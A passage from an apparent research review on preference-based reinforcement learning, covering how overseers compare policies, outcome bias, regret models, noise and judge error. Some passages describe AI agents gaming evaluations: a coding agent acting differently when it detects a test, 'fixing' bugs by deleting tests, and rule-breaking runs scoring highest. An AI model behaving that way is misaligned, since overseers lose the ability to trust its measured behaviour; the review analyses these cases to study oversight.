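The learner received six pieces of computer-generated feedback, all consistent with Alice's reward: three comparisons of trajectories, two comparisons of policies and one demonstration. Four of the five comparisons included a numerical margin as well as which option was better. The policy comparisons and the demonstration used arrangements of objects that differed from the one on the road in question. Rob-ReL also had the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment did not test how well it works with limited data.

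The rewards that fit the feedback allowed differences from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A learner that picked one of those rewards arbitrarily would have a worst-case error of about 1.64. Rob-ReL's actual error was 0.19. But the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which policy Alice would prefer. Lazzati and Metelli did not repeat the calculation without the two policy comparisons, so it is unclear how much those comparisons narrowed the range.

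## What an overseer sees and judges when comparing policies

The proofs about policy comparisons assume an overseer who knows which of two policies has the higher value. But a policy's value is an average over every run it might produce, which nobody can observe directly. In Lazzati and Metelli's definition, the overseer sees two sets of recorded runs, one from each policy, and states a preference between the sets. They then treat this preference as a comparison of the policies' values. Whether the preference reflects those values depends on what the recordings happen to show and what people pay attention to when judging them.

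### Ways of showing a policy

An overseer could learn about the coding agent's two rules in several ways:

| Form | What the overseer sees | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of runs | Ten recordings of each rule | Anything that did not happen in those ten |
| Selected moments | Only tasks on which the first attempt failed | How common such tasks are |
| Summary statistics | Retry: 90% fixed, 10% damaged, no interruptions. Ask: 100% fixed, none damaged, 50% interrupted | Anything nobody counted |
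| Written rule | "After a failure, ask" | What happens when the agent follows it |

An overseer who watches a batch of runs sees both the behaviour and its consequences, but a batch of ten retry runs has a 35% chance of containing no disaster. In that case, the retry rule would look perfect, with ten fixes and no interruptions.

Watching many runs also takes time, which a better display can reduce. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a tool that lets people compare groups of trajectories instead of pairs. Ten people who use reinforcement learning daily gave feedback for 21 minutes with each tool and stated 86.7% more preferences when comparing groups. Policies trained on the group preferences earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 with pairs, and were better in seven of the ten sessions. With so few people, the difference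 in reward was not statistically significant. Participants still judged trajectories, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well people can judge a policy from a batch.

A program can also choose which moments to show. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (2018) picks the states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the returns the agent predicts for its best and worst actions. In their study, people assessed Pac-Man-playing agents more accurately from clips of these states than from baseline summaries. But the method depends on the agent's predictions, so if a coding agent does not expect a retry to do damage, the algorithm may leave out the moment before the damage.

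Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir (2022), in *"I Don't Think So"*, instead showed people states in which two agents would act differently. People were better at choosing between the agents with these clips than with separate highlights of each. For the coding agent, this means showing only tasks on which the first attempt failed. One retry run in five then ends in disaster, instead of one in ten, and the asking rule needs only four runs per side, instead of seven, to win more than half of batch comparisons. But the overseer no longer sees how often the two rules differ. If the first attempt failed on only one task in a thousand, the choice of rule would hardly matter, but the clips would look the same as if failures were common.

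Summary statistics give the overseer enough information if the reward depends only on what the statistics count. Given the rewards from the earlier example, the overseer can calculate the value of each rule from the rates in the table. But if the agent sometimes "fixes" a bug by deleting the test that exposed it, these statistics would count that as a fix.

For language models, a program can write the summary. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose qualities on which two models' replies differ, such as tone or formatting, and then measures them. In real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, these qualities predicted with 80% accuracy which model had written a reply, but predicted with only 61% accuracy which reply people preferred, where guessing would give 50%. A description can distinguish two policies well and still miss most of the reasons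 for preferring one.

A written rule is unaffected by luck and can cover situations that have not yet come up. But an overseer who reads "after a failure, ask" still has to know or guess how often a retry does damage. Many learned policies also can't be stated briefly. In Akrour's work, a policy was a neural network, and small changes to its parameters could drastically change a robot's behaviour. Learning preferences from those parameters had failed in earlier experiments. The group instead described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each typical combination of sensor and motor readings.

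*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have done more work on how agents learn from people than on how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy. A limited search of papers from June 2024 onwards found no experiment in which the same people compared both single runs and whole policies on one task, though one may exist. Without such an experiment, we can't say which kind of judgement people make more accurately.

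### Judging a decision by its luck

People who know how a decision turned out tend to let the result affect their opinion of it. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with students. In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students had all the relevant information that the physician had, but they rated the decision as better if they read that the patient had survived. Gambles with money produced the same effect. The students the researchers asked generally felt that they should not take the outcome into account, but they did so anyway.

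An overseer who watches one successful retry is in a similar position, because nothing in the run shows that retries sometimes do damage.

An overseer who prefers the lucky retry has answered correctly if the learner treats the answer as a statement about that run's return, as Christiano and colleagues did. The learner then has to combine many such answers and account for how often each outcome occurs. If the learner instead treats the answer as a judgment of the policy, it will credit the policy for good luck. A larger batch reduces this problem because luck tends to average out.

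People can also be inconsistent when luck plays no part. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback while watching an agent, and nearly identical stretches of behaviour received very different ratings at different times.

### Partial return and regret

When someone prefers one clip to another, the preference could be about what happened in the clip or about how well the agent acted. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared a model of each kind. The first is the standard one, in which people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. In the second, people prefer the clip with the lower *regret*, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones:

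$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the clip, $V^*(s_t)$ is the average return from state $s_t$ onwards if the agent always acts as well as possible, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the same average if it first takes action $a_t$. Both models use a logistic curve to turn differences into probabilities.

Knox and colleagues give an example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is undamaged but about to crash. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and they suspect most people would prefer it.

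The models also differ in whether luck affects a judge's preference. Suppose the coding agent's first attempt has failed. Asking for help leads to a return of 7, while retrying leads to a return of 10 80% of the time and −20 otherwise, an average of 4. Retrying therefore has a regret of 3, whether or not it works. A judge who follows the partial-return model prefers a successful retry to a request for help 95% of the time, while a judge who follows the regret model prefers the request 95% of the time.

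A judge of regret can therefore reveal which policy is better from only one run of each. In the earlier gamble between outcomes X and Y, an error-free judge of returns gave the same answers whether X was worth 10 or 7, but an error-free judge of regret answers differently in the two cases. If X is worth 10, the gamble is the better choice, and this judge prefers it to the safe option even when it ended in Y. If X is worth 7, the judge prefers the safe option even when the gamble ended in X. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind always determine which policies are best, even if the judge makes errors.

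The drawback is that the overseer must already know how good each action is. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less realistic for people with less expertise. An overseer who doesn't know how often retries do damage can't judge the regret of a retry, and watching one run won't help much.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. After practicing, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

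The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial return model did. Its average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%, so both left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more.

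With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model also led to a nearly optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did. With 180 or more, both always led to one. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than moving at random.

This experiment did not test how people treat luck, because every action in the delivery task had a fixed result. It showed that people consider where a clip starts and ends as well as the rewards in between. That fits another version of regret, which uses the state the agent actually reached:

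$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $G(\sigma)$ is the partial return. When actions have fixed results, the two versions are equal. When results depend on chance, this one gives credit for luck. A successful retry has a regret of 7 − 10 = −3, which makes it look better than the best available action. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is put. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that telling people to judge the decision may not be enough.

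### When the learner assumes the wrong model

The standard method assumes that people judge partial return, yet it often works well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people judge regret but the method treats their judgments as comparisons of partial return, the "reward" it learns for each action is the action's *advantage*, which is its regret with the sign reversed.

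In the coding example, the learner would value every retry, successful or not, at 4, which is 3 less than asking. This is right on average but wrong for each outcome, since a success is worth 10 and a failure −20. The error redistributes reward over next states, which is one of the changes to a reward that leave the order of policies the same. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact advantages still finds the best policies. However, estimated advantages contain errors. For example, if the estimates for a series of actions that returns to its starting point add up to a positive total, the agent may keep repeating the series instead of finishing the task.

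As with other redistributions, the mistake can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an update makes retries succeed 95% of the time, raising their average return to 8.5. Retrying is now better than asking, but a learner that has recorded a return of 4 for every retry would still ask.

Researchers can try to get people to answer the way a preference model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests training and interfaces meant to make people judge by partial return, by regret, or by the change in expected return over a clip. In one experiment, participants saw each clip's calculated regret or partial return while choosing. Calculating these values requires knowing the reward, which in practice the learner is still trying to find out, so an overseer would need training or a differently worded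 question instead.

### Recording which policy produced each clip

A learner can get more information about policies from clips if it is told which policy produced each one. Suppose two coding policies rewrite a function, but only the first then tests it. Overseers may like the first policy's clips and dislike the second's, even if the rewrites look the same. A learner that assumes every clip came from the best policy will attribute the difference to chance, and so overestimate how risky it is to rewrite a function.

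Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, avoid this by storing a policy label with each clip. The overseer still compares clips and never sees the labels. The learner scores each step by

$$V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)$ is the average return if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then continues with its own policy $\pi$. Knox and colleagues' version instead assumes that it will act as well as possible from then on. Training on the new score makes the actions in preferred clips more likely. It also moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced those clips and away from the policies that produced the rejected ones.

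The experiments tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Some of the datasets mixed clips from policies with different success rates. In the mixed dataset with only one comparison per clip, the method succeeded 66% of the time, averaged over the six tasks, compared with 40% for a similar method without labels and 58% for one that first learns a reward function. The labelled method beat the unlabelled one in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and was the best of the four methods tested in 14.

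A test by Cho and colleagues gives better evidence that the labels themselves helped. They replaced the labels with a guess that each clip came from a policy that always takes exactly the actions shown. Performance fell slightly when the clips came from similar policies and much more when they came from different ones.

The preferences in these experiments came from a program that had already mastered each task, not from people. The program judged clips by their estimated regret, which suits a method based on regret. The results show that labels are useful if overseers judge in roughly this way. Developers can supply the labels with almost no effort, because they usually know which version of an agent produced a recording.

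### How many judgements a learner needs

Akrour's group tested their method *APRIL*, which needed only a couple of dozen rankings, on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley by rocking back and forth. In the second, a doctor chooses a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, and higher doses shrink the tumour but are more toxic.

After each demonstration, a simulated expert reported whether it was better than the best one so far. The program kept track of which scoring rules fitted all the answers. To choose the next policy, it estimated how the new demonstration and the current best would score under each of those rules, and looked for the policy that made the higher of the two scores largest on average. On both tasks, the program needed 15 demonstrations to catch up with a method that had started with an expert's own demonstration.

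The simulated expert never contradicted itself. In the cancer task, it preferred the run that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. Each policy was run only once, and the patient's response was partly random, so a policy could win by luck. The small number of rankings is therefore evidence that choosing questions carefully helps, but not that a person could tell which of two policies is better from one run of each.

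Christiano and colleagues chose short clips because whole trajectories take about ten times as long to judge. But they estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, so they used more human time in total, though less than ten times as much. They were also teaching harder tasks, including Atari games, so these totals don't show which method is more efficient. If the overseer has to watch several trajectories from each policy, each answer takes even longer.

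### Asking patients what matters to them

Patients usually can't compare two courses of treatment from experience because each patient goes through only one, as Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*. Their method, LUQ-Learning, instead estimates how much each patient cares about different outcomes and then calculates which regime serves that patient best.

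They designed their simulations around BEST, a two-stage SMART for chronic low back pain that expects to enrol at least 600 people. The patients answer 12 questions that each ask them to choose between two described scenarios. They also rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction with their latest treatment from one to seven. A statistical model turns the answers into estimated weights $w_j$, which add up to 1. If $Y_j$ is the result on outcome $j$, the patient's utility is

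$$U = \sum_j w_j Y_j$$

and the expected utility of treatment $a$ for a patient with history $H$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid H, a] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[w_j \mid H]\;\mathbb{E}[Y_j \mid H, a]$$

Researchers can estimate the two factors separately, the first from the questionnaires and the second from the trial's results. This works only if a patient's weights are independent of the choice of treatment and its results, given the patient's history, including the questionnaires. It could fail if patients who care most about mobility also do their exercises more faithfully, and the questionnaires don't fully measure how much they care.

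The table shows how much each method improved the average utility over the treatments assigned in the simulated trial:

| Method | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-Learning | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for all outcomes | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Maximize final satisfaction rating | 0.116 | 0.341 |

Estimating the weights helped only slightly compared with weighting all outcomes equally, and knowing them exactly would not have helped much more. With 4,800 patients, maximizing the satisfaction rating did best of the four methods. This is surprising because the true weights define the utility that all four are meant to increase. It suggests that errors in predicting the outcomes mattered more here than errors in the weights.

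Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, allow the weights a patient gives to effectiveness and side effects to change between stages. They describe a student with epilepsy who lives in a city and avoids drugs that dull the mind, accepting a higher risk of seizures and giving up driving as a result. After moving to the suburbs, the student needs to drive and accepts the drugs' side effects to lower the risk of seizures. Their method estimates these weights from a questionnaire at each stage, then builds a decision tree for choosing treatments.

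In a simulation with one decision, two treatments and 300 patients, APP-RL chose the right treatment for 87% of patients, compared with 71% for an earlier preference-based method. With 1,000 patients, the figures were 97% and 77%. The correct rule in this simulation was itself a small decision tree, which favoured APP-RL. In a simulation with two stages, three treatments at each and 1,000 patients, APP-RL chose correctly at both stages for 90–92% of patients when the correct rules were trees and for 82–83% when they were not. Random choices would be right at both stages for about 11%.

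The same approach could work for the coding agent. Over ten tasks, the asking rule gives one more fix and one fewer case of damage than the retry rule, but causes five interruptions. An overseer can decide whether that is a good trade without watching any runs, which avoids outcome bias. But the questions cover only the outcomes someone thought to include, and someone still has to estimate how often each outcome occurs under each rule.

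### Whether the policy behaves the same in use

A batch of runs is informative only if the policy will behave in use as it did in the recordings. The recorded tasks may be easier than the ones in use. If the first attempt works on nine out of ten recorded tasks, the retry rule has a value of 9.4 and the asking rule 9.7, so the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3. If the recordings also come from a disposable copy of the code, where nobody has to repair the damage, the retry rule may look better than the asking rule.

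The people giving the feedback can also differ from the people the policy will serve. Zitovsky and colleagues warn that culture, region and income affect the preferences patients report, so weights from one population may not suit another.

A policy may also behave differently when someone is watching. Suppose a coding agent asks for help when it detects a test and retries otherwise. This is still a single policy, because a policy covers every situation and "being tested" is part of the state. Its recordings would look exactly like those of the asking rule, with an average return of 8.5, but in use it would average 7. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal the difference, because the agent would detect a test in all of them.

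Language models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model that considers this possibility may still act as it would in ordinary use, but overseers cannot confirm this from recordings of tests alone. They could record ordinary use instead, but they would then have less control over which policy works on which tasks, so one policy might look better only because its tasks were easier.

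## Variance and the number of comparisons needed

Even when recordings show how two policies behave in ordinary use, the worse one can look better by chance. More episodes reduce only some of this noise, so the number of episodes and verdicts an overseer needs depends on where the noise comes from.

### Three sources of noise

Chance in the environment determines which bugs the coding agent gets and whether a retry works. The policy may also act randomly, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and so can try to fix the same bug in different ways. The judge can also make mistakes.

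The environment and the policy both make the return vary from episode to episode. If $u$ stands for everything the environment leaves to chance, the variance of the return $G$ splits into two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[G \mid u]\right)}_{\text{environment}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}(G \mid u)\right]}_{\text{policy}}$$

Suppose both policies have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the judge compares the averages of $M$ independent episodes from each. The difference the judge perceives then has variance

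$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{M} + \tau^2$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the judge's error in one verdict. A larger batch shrinks the noise from the environment and the policy. It also averages out slips in reading single episodes. It does not help with errors about the comparison as a whole, such as losing track of which side had the worse runs, and $\tau$ stands for those.

The policy's own randomness can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. An agent's score on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word.

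In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent with a language model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each run by the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above a punctual one. Within a typical pairing, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. When they compared three runs of one pairing with three of another, the weaker pairing scored higher 28–44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

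### A small gap between two bell curves

Suppose the returns of two policies follow bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the better policy's value is higher by $\Delta = 0.2\sigma$. The difference between two random runs has an average of $0.2\sigma$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A judge who never makes a mistake therefore prefers the better policy's run with probability

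$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.556$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. To identify the better policy with 95% confidence by majority vote, the judge has to compare about 214 pairs, or 428 episodes.

A judge who could average a whole batch exactly would need fewer episodes. With $M$ episodes from each policy, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/M}$. The better policy has the higher average 95% of the time when the true gap of $0.2\sigma$ equals 1.645 of these standard deviations. This takes about 135 episodes from each policy, or 270 in total.

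The difference arises because a vote records who won but not by how much. Near its centre, the standard bell curve has a height of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so for a small gap the chance of a correct vote is about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

The share of correct votes among $n$ pairs has a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Dividing each method's expected lead by its standard deviation gives

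$$\text{votes: } \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{\pi}} \qquad\qquad \text{averages: } \frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}$$

The two methods perform equally well when averaging uses $2/\pi$, or about 64%, as many episodes as voting. Halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes either method needs. Voting often does worse than this when returns don't follow a bell curve. If returns are lopsided, as in the earlier example of a rare payoff of 10, more votes on single episodes can make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

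Tests of robots show a similar advantage for recording more than success or failure, which scores a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that uses partial scores and can stop early. It starts with the number 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a weight chosen from the earlier trials. The experimenter declares the new policy better if the number reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, this happens at most 5% of the time, however often the experimenter checks. In their data from real and simulated robots, the test needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods that fix the number of trials in advance, and up to 50% fewer than early-stopping tests that record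 only success or failure.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the judge also makes a random error in each verdict, with a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$, the same size as the gap. If the judge compares single runs, the standard deviation of the perceived difference rises only from $1.414\sigma$ to $1.428\sigma$, because luck adds much more variance than the judge's error does. The number of pairs needed rises from about 214 to 218.

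For a single verdict on two batches, the error matters much more. As the batches grow, luck disappears and the judge's error remains, so the accuracy approaches $\Phi(0.2/0.2)$, or 84%, and can never exceed it. The overseer can still reach 95% by collecting several verdicts on fresh batches and taking the majority, provided the judge's errors are independent:

| Episodes per side | Accuracy of one verdict | Verdicts needed for 95% | Episodes needed in total |
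|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 218 | 436 |
| 4 | 60.7% | 59 | 472 |
| 10 | 65.8% | 27 | 540 |
| 25 | 71.8% | 13 | 650 |
| 50 | 76.0% | 9 | 900 |
| 100 | 79.3% | 7 | 1,400 |

Larger batches now save verdicts but use more episodes.

A judge may instead lean towards the same policy every time, perhaps because of its writing style. If this leaning also has a standard deviation of $0.2\sigma$ across possible judges, the 84% limit applies to single pairs too, no matter how many the judge compares, and only adding judges can raise it. Five judges with independent leanings, each comparing plenty of episodes, would reach about 97% by majority vote.

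Evidence from language models that act as judges suggests that both kinds of error matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in such scores to differences between repeated judgements of the same question. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that scores varied about 13 times more when the judge changed than when one judge repeated its work. *CyclicJudge* (2026) finds that a judge's general strictness or leniency can dominate the variation in scores. That strictness cancels out if the same judge compares both policies and treats them equally, but favouritism towards one policy does not.

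In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured favouritism using 350,000 judgements. When judges scored one reply at a time on MT-Bench, a set of test prompts, two judges with 30 prompts were as reliable as one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher standard of reliability with any number of prompts. When judges compared two systems' replies directly, favouritism almost vanished and one judge was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when it came second, so the judge should see each pair in both orders. All these judges were language models, and the results may differ for human judges.

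### What each design costs

Let $K$ be the number of verdicts and $M$ the number of episodes per side for each. If producing an episode, reading it and giving a verdict have separate prices, the total cost is

$$C = 2KM\,(c_{\text{produce}} + c_{\text{read}}) + K\,c_{\text{verdict}}$$

If the judge can average a batch exactly, one large batch is cheapest whatever verdicts and episodes cost, because it needs 270 episodes and one verdict, while single pairs need 428 episodes and 214 verdicts. With the judge's error from the table, the cheapest batch size depends on how much a verdict costs relative to an episode, including the cost of reading the episode. Among the batch sizes in the table, single pairs are cheapest if a verdict costs less than about a quarter as much as an episode, batches of four if it costs between about a quarter and twice as much, and batches of ten if it costs between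 about two and eight times as much.

Suppose a coding run costs \$1 to produce and \$5 of someone's time to read, and each verdict takes \$1 of time. Comparing single pairs then costs about \$2,800 in total, and comparing batches of ten costs about \$3,300. If a run instead costs 8 cents, a program summarizes it for almost nothing, and an expert charges \$5 per verdict, single pairs cost about \$1,125 and batches of 25 cost about \$117.

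Real prices vary widely. At list prices, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the cost of the same job at \$0.08 per run with one agent and \$1.86 with another, although both used the same language model. Their results also show the danger of scoring runs without reading them. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores, so a summary that listed only scores would have presented rule-breaking runs as the best work.

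The table assumes that the judge's error is the same for every batch size, which probably makes large batches look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues argue that batches should not be much harder to judge than single runs unless the batches are very large. In *Sign-SZPO*, two of the same researchers, Zhang and Ying, are less confident and recommend small batches because people may not add up many returns accurately. Neither paper tested this on people.

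### Running both policies on the same tasks

An overseer can also reduce the noise by giving both policies the same starting situations. If their returns have correlation $\rho$ across those situations, the variance of the difference between two runs falls from $2\sigma^2$ to

$$\text{Var}(G_1 - G_2) = 2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

In the bell-curve example without judge error, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of pairs needed from 214 to about 108, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to about 23. With the judge's error included, a correlation of 0.9 requires 27 pairs. Unmatched batches of ten require the same number of verdicts but use 540 episodes instead of 54. The judge's error accounts for a sixth of the variance in the matched case, so further matching would save less.

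For the coding agent, matching helps much less. When the retry rule and the asking rule work on the same bugs, their returns have a correlation of one third, but the retry rule's returns have a standard deviation of 9 and the asking rule's only 1.5. Most of the noise comes from rare failed retries, and the asking rule has no similar failures to cancel them. Matching therefore reduces the variance of the difference by only 11%, from 83.25 to 74.25.

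*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why matching often needs to be combined with repetition. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant without matching. Comparing their answers problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, because some problems are harder than others for both models. Averaging several attempts at each problem, without matching, also lowers it to 8 points, by reducing the models' own randomness. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

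In a simulator, experimenters can match the random numbers as well as the task by reusing the *seed* that generates them. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared government policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 seeds for each. The correlations between outcomes from the same seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the change in wealth inequality excluded zero with matching (−0.052 to −0.027) but included it when the matching was ignored (−0.097 to 0.018).

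Matching the tasks saves comparisons only if the two policies' results are positively correlated. If one policy does well on the tasks where the other does badly, the correlation is negative and matching increases the noise. The overseer might still want to match the tasks so that neither policy gets an easier set.

### Finding out which action mattered

A reliable verdict on which of two policies is better may still provide little information about how to improve them. Suppose the policies make different choices in 21 equally important situations, and in each one either choice is equally likely to be better. If an error-free judge says that the first policy is better overall, the chance that it made the better choice in any particular situation rises only from 50% to 59%. If the policies differed in just one situation, the verdict would show which choice was better there. In reinforcement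 learning, *credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result.

Besides using short clips, a learner can make comparisons easier by using batches that differ in one action. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), works backwards from the last step and follows each action it tests with the best later actions it has already found. The two batches in a comparison therefore start in the same state and follow the same rule after the first action. To reach the states it needs to test, BSAD uses an exploration bonus that steers the agent towards states it has rarely visited.

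If the batches are large enough for the best action to win more than half of its comparisons, BSAD finds the best policy with probability of about $1-\delta$ within

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{S A^3 H^3 M \log(1/\delta)}{(\bar\Delta\, q)^2}\right)$$

episodes, where $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps. $\bar\Delta$ is the smallest margin above one half by which a best action wins its batch comparisons. $q$ is the chance of reaching the state that is hardest to reach, under the policy most likely to get there. Doubling the number of actions multiplies the bound by eight, and a state that the agent can reach only one time in a hundred multiplies it by 10,000.

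BSAD uses at most one verdict per $2M$ episodes, so dividing the bound by $2M$ gives a bound on verdicts. If $M$ grows as the gap in value shrinks, the margin $\bar\Delta$ stays roughly constant, so smaller gaps require more episodes but hardly any more verdicts. This holds only because the theorem assumes a judge who never errs. With a fixed error like the one in the bell-curve example, smaller gaps would require more verdicts too.

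Xu and colleagues use a similar backward search in their algorithm, PEPS, but compare single runs. Its return is between 0 and 1, and it aims for a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. One version needs about

$$O\left(\frac{H^2 S A \log(S/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

comparisons. No algorithm can need fewer than about $SA/\epsilon^2$, so this is within a factor of about $H^2$ of the best possible. Xu and colleagues count comparisons separately from steps in the environment, because people's judgements usually cost more. When $\epsilon$ is very small, another version of PEPS uses fewer steps by a factor of about $H/\epsilon$, but more comparisons by a factor of about $S/H$. Which version is cheaper depends on the price of each.

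### Sharing information between episodes

BSAD and PEPS learn about each state separately, so a verdict about one bug does not help with another. A reward model can apply what it learns from one episode to many others. Suppose the coding agent's return depends only on whether the bug was fixed, whether anything broke and how often the agent interrupted someone. The learner then has only three weights to estimate, and every comparison helps estimate them, whatever the task. Once it knows the weights, it can estimate a policy's value from episodes that nobody has read, including episodes from other policies if it reweights those episodes properly.

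Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, prove a bound for this kind of learner. They assume that it can describe every trajectory with $k$ known features, that the score is a weighted sum of these features, and that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the learner runs two policies once and gets one comparison. Its *regret* is the total amount by which the average value of the two policies falls short of the best value over $T$ rounds. With known transition probabilities, this is at most

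$$\tilde{O}\left(S H k \sqrt{T}\right)$$

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The number of actions does not appear in the bound unless the learner also has to learn the transition probabilities, because the learner estimates feature weights instead of testing each action.

This learner learns little from easy comparisons, where almost every judge would give the same answer. The range of weights it must consider grows with a factor $\kappa$, which measures how flat the logistic curve can become. This factor is 4 if all trajectories have equal scores but about 405 if scores can differ by 6, because a gap that large makes a comparison very easy. More comparisons can't make up for a feature that the learner leaves out.

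### Comparing a policy with a slightly altered copy

Many policies are neural networks with far too many possible states to test one by one. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, avoid both the state-by-state search and the reward model. Their algorithm, ZPG, repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to all of the policy's parameters.
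2. Run the original and the altered policy $N$ times each, and ask for $J$ judgements of each pair of runs.
3. Convert the share of votes for each run into a difference in return, using the judge's known noise model, and average these differences over the pairs.
4. Move the parameters in the direction of the change if the average is positive and the opposite way if it is negative, with a larger move for a larger difference.

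ZPG doesn't identify which action mattered. It finds out only whether one random direction improves the policy, and with $d$ parameters a random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the squared slope of the value function. After $T$ updates, the average squared slope is at most of the order

$$\underbrace{\frac{Hd}{T}}_{\text{too few updates}} + \underbrace{\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log J}}{\sqrt{J}}}_{\text{judge's errors}} + \underbrace{\frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}}_{\text{luck in the runs}}$$

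More judgements of the same pair reduce only the judge's errors, and more pairs reduce only the luck in the runs. The bound is very pessimistic. Even with 1,000 parameters, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the term for the judge's errors falls below 1 only after about a trillion judgements per pair.

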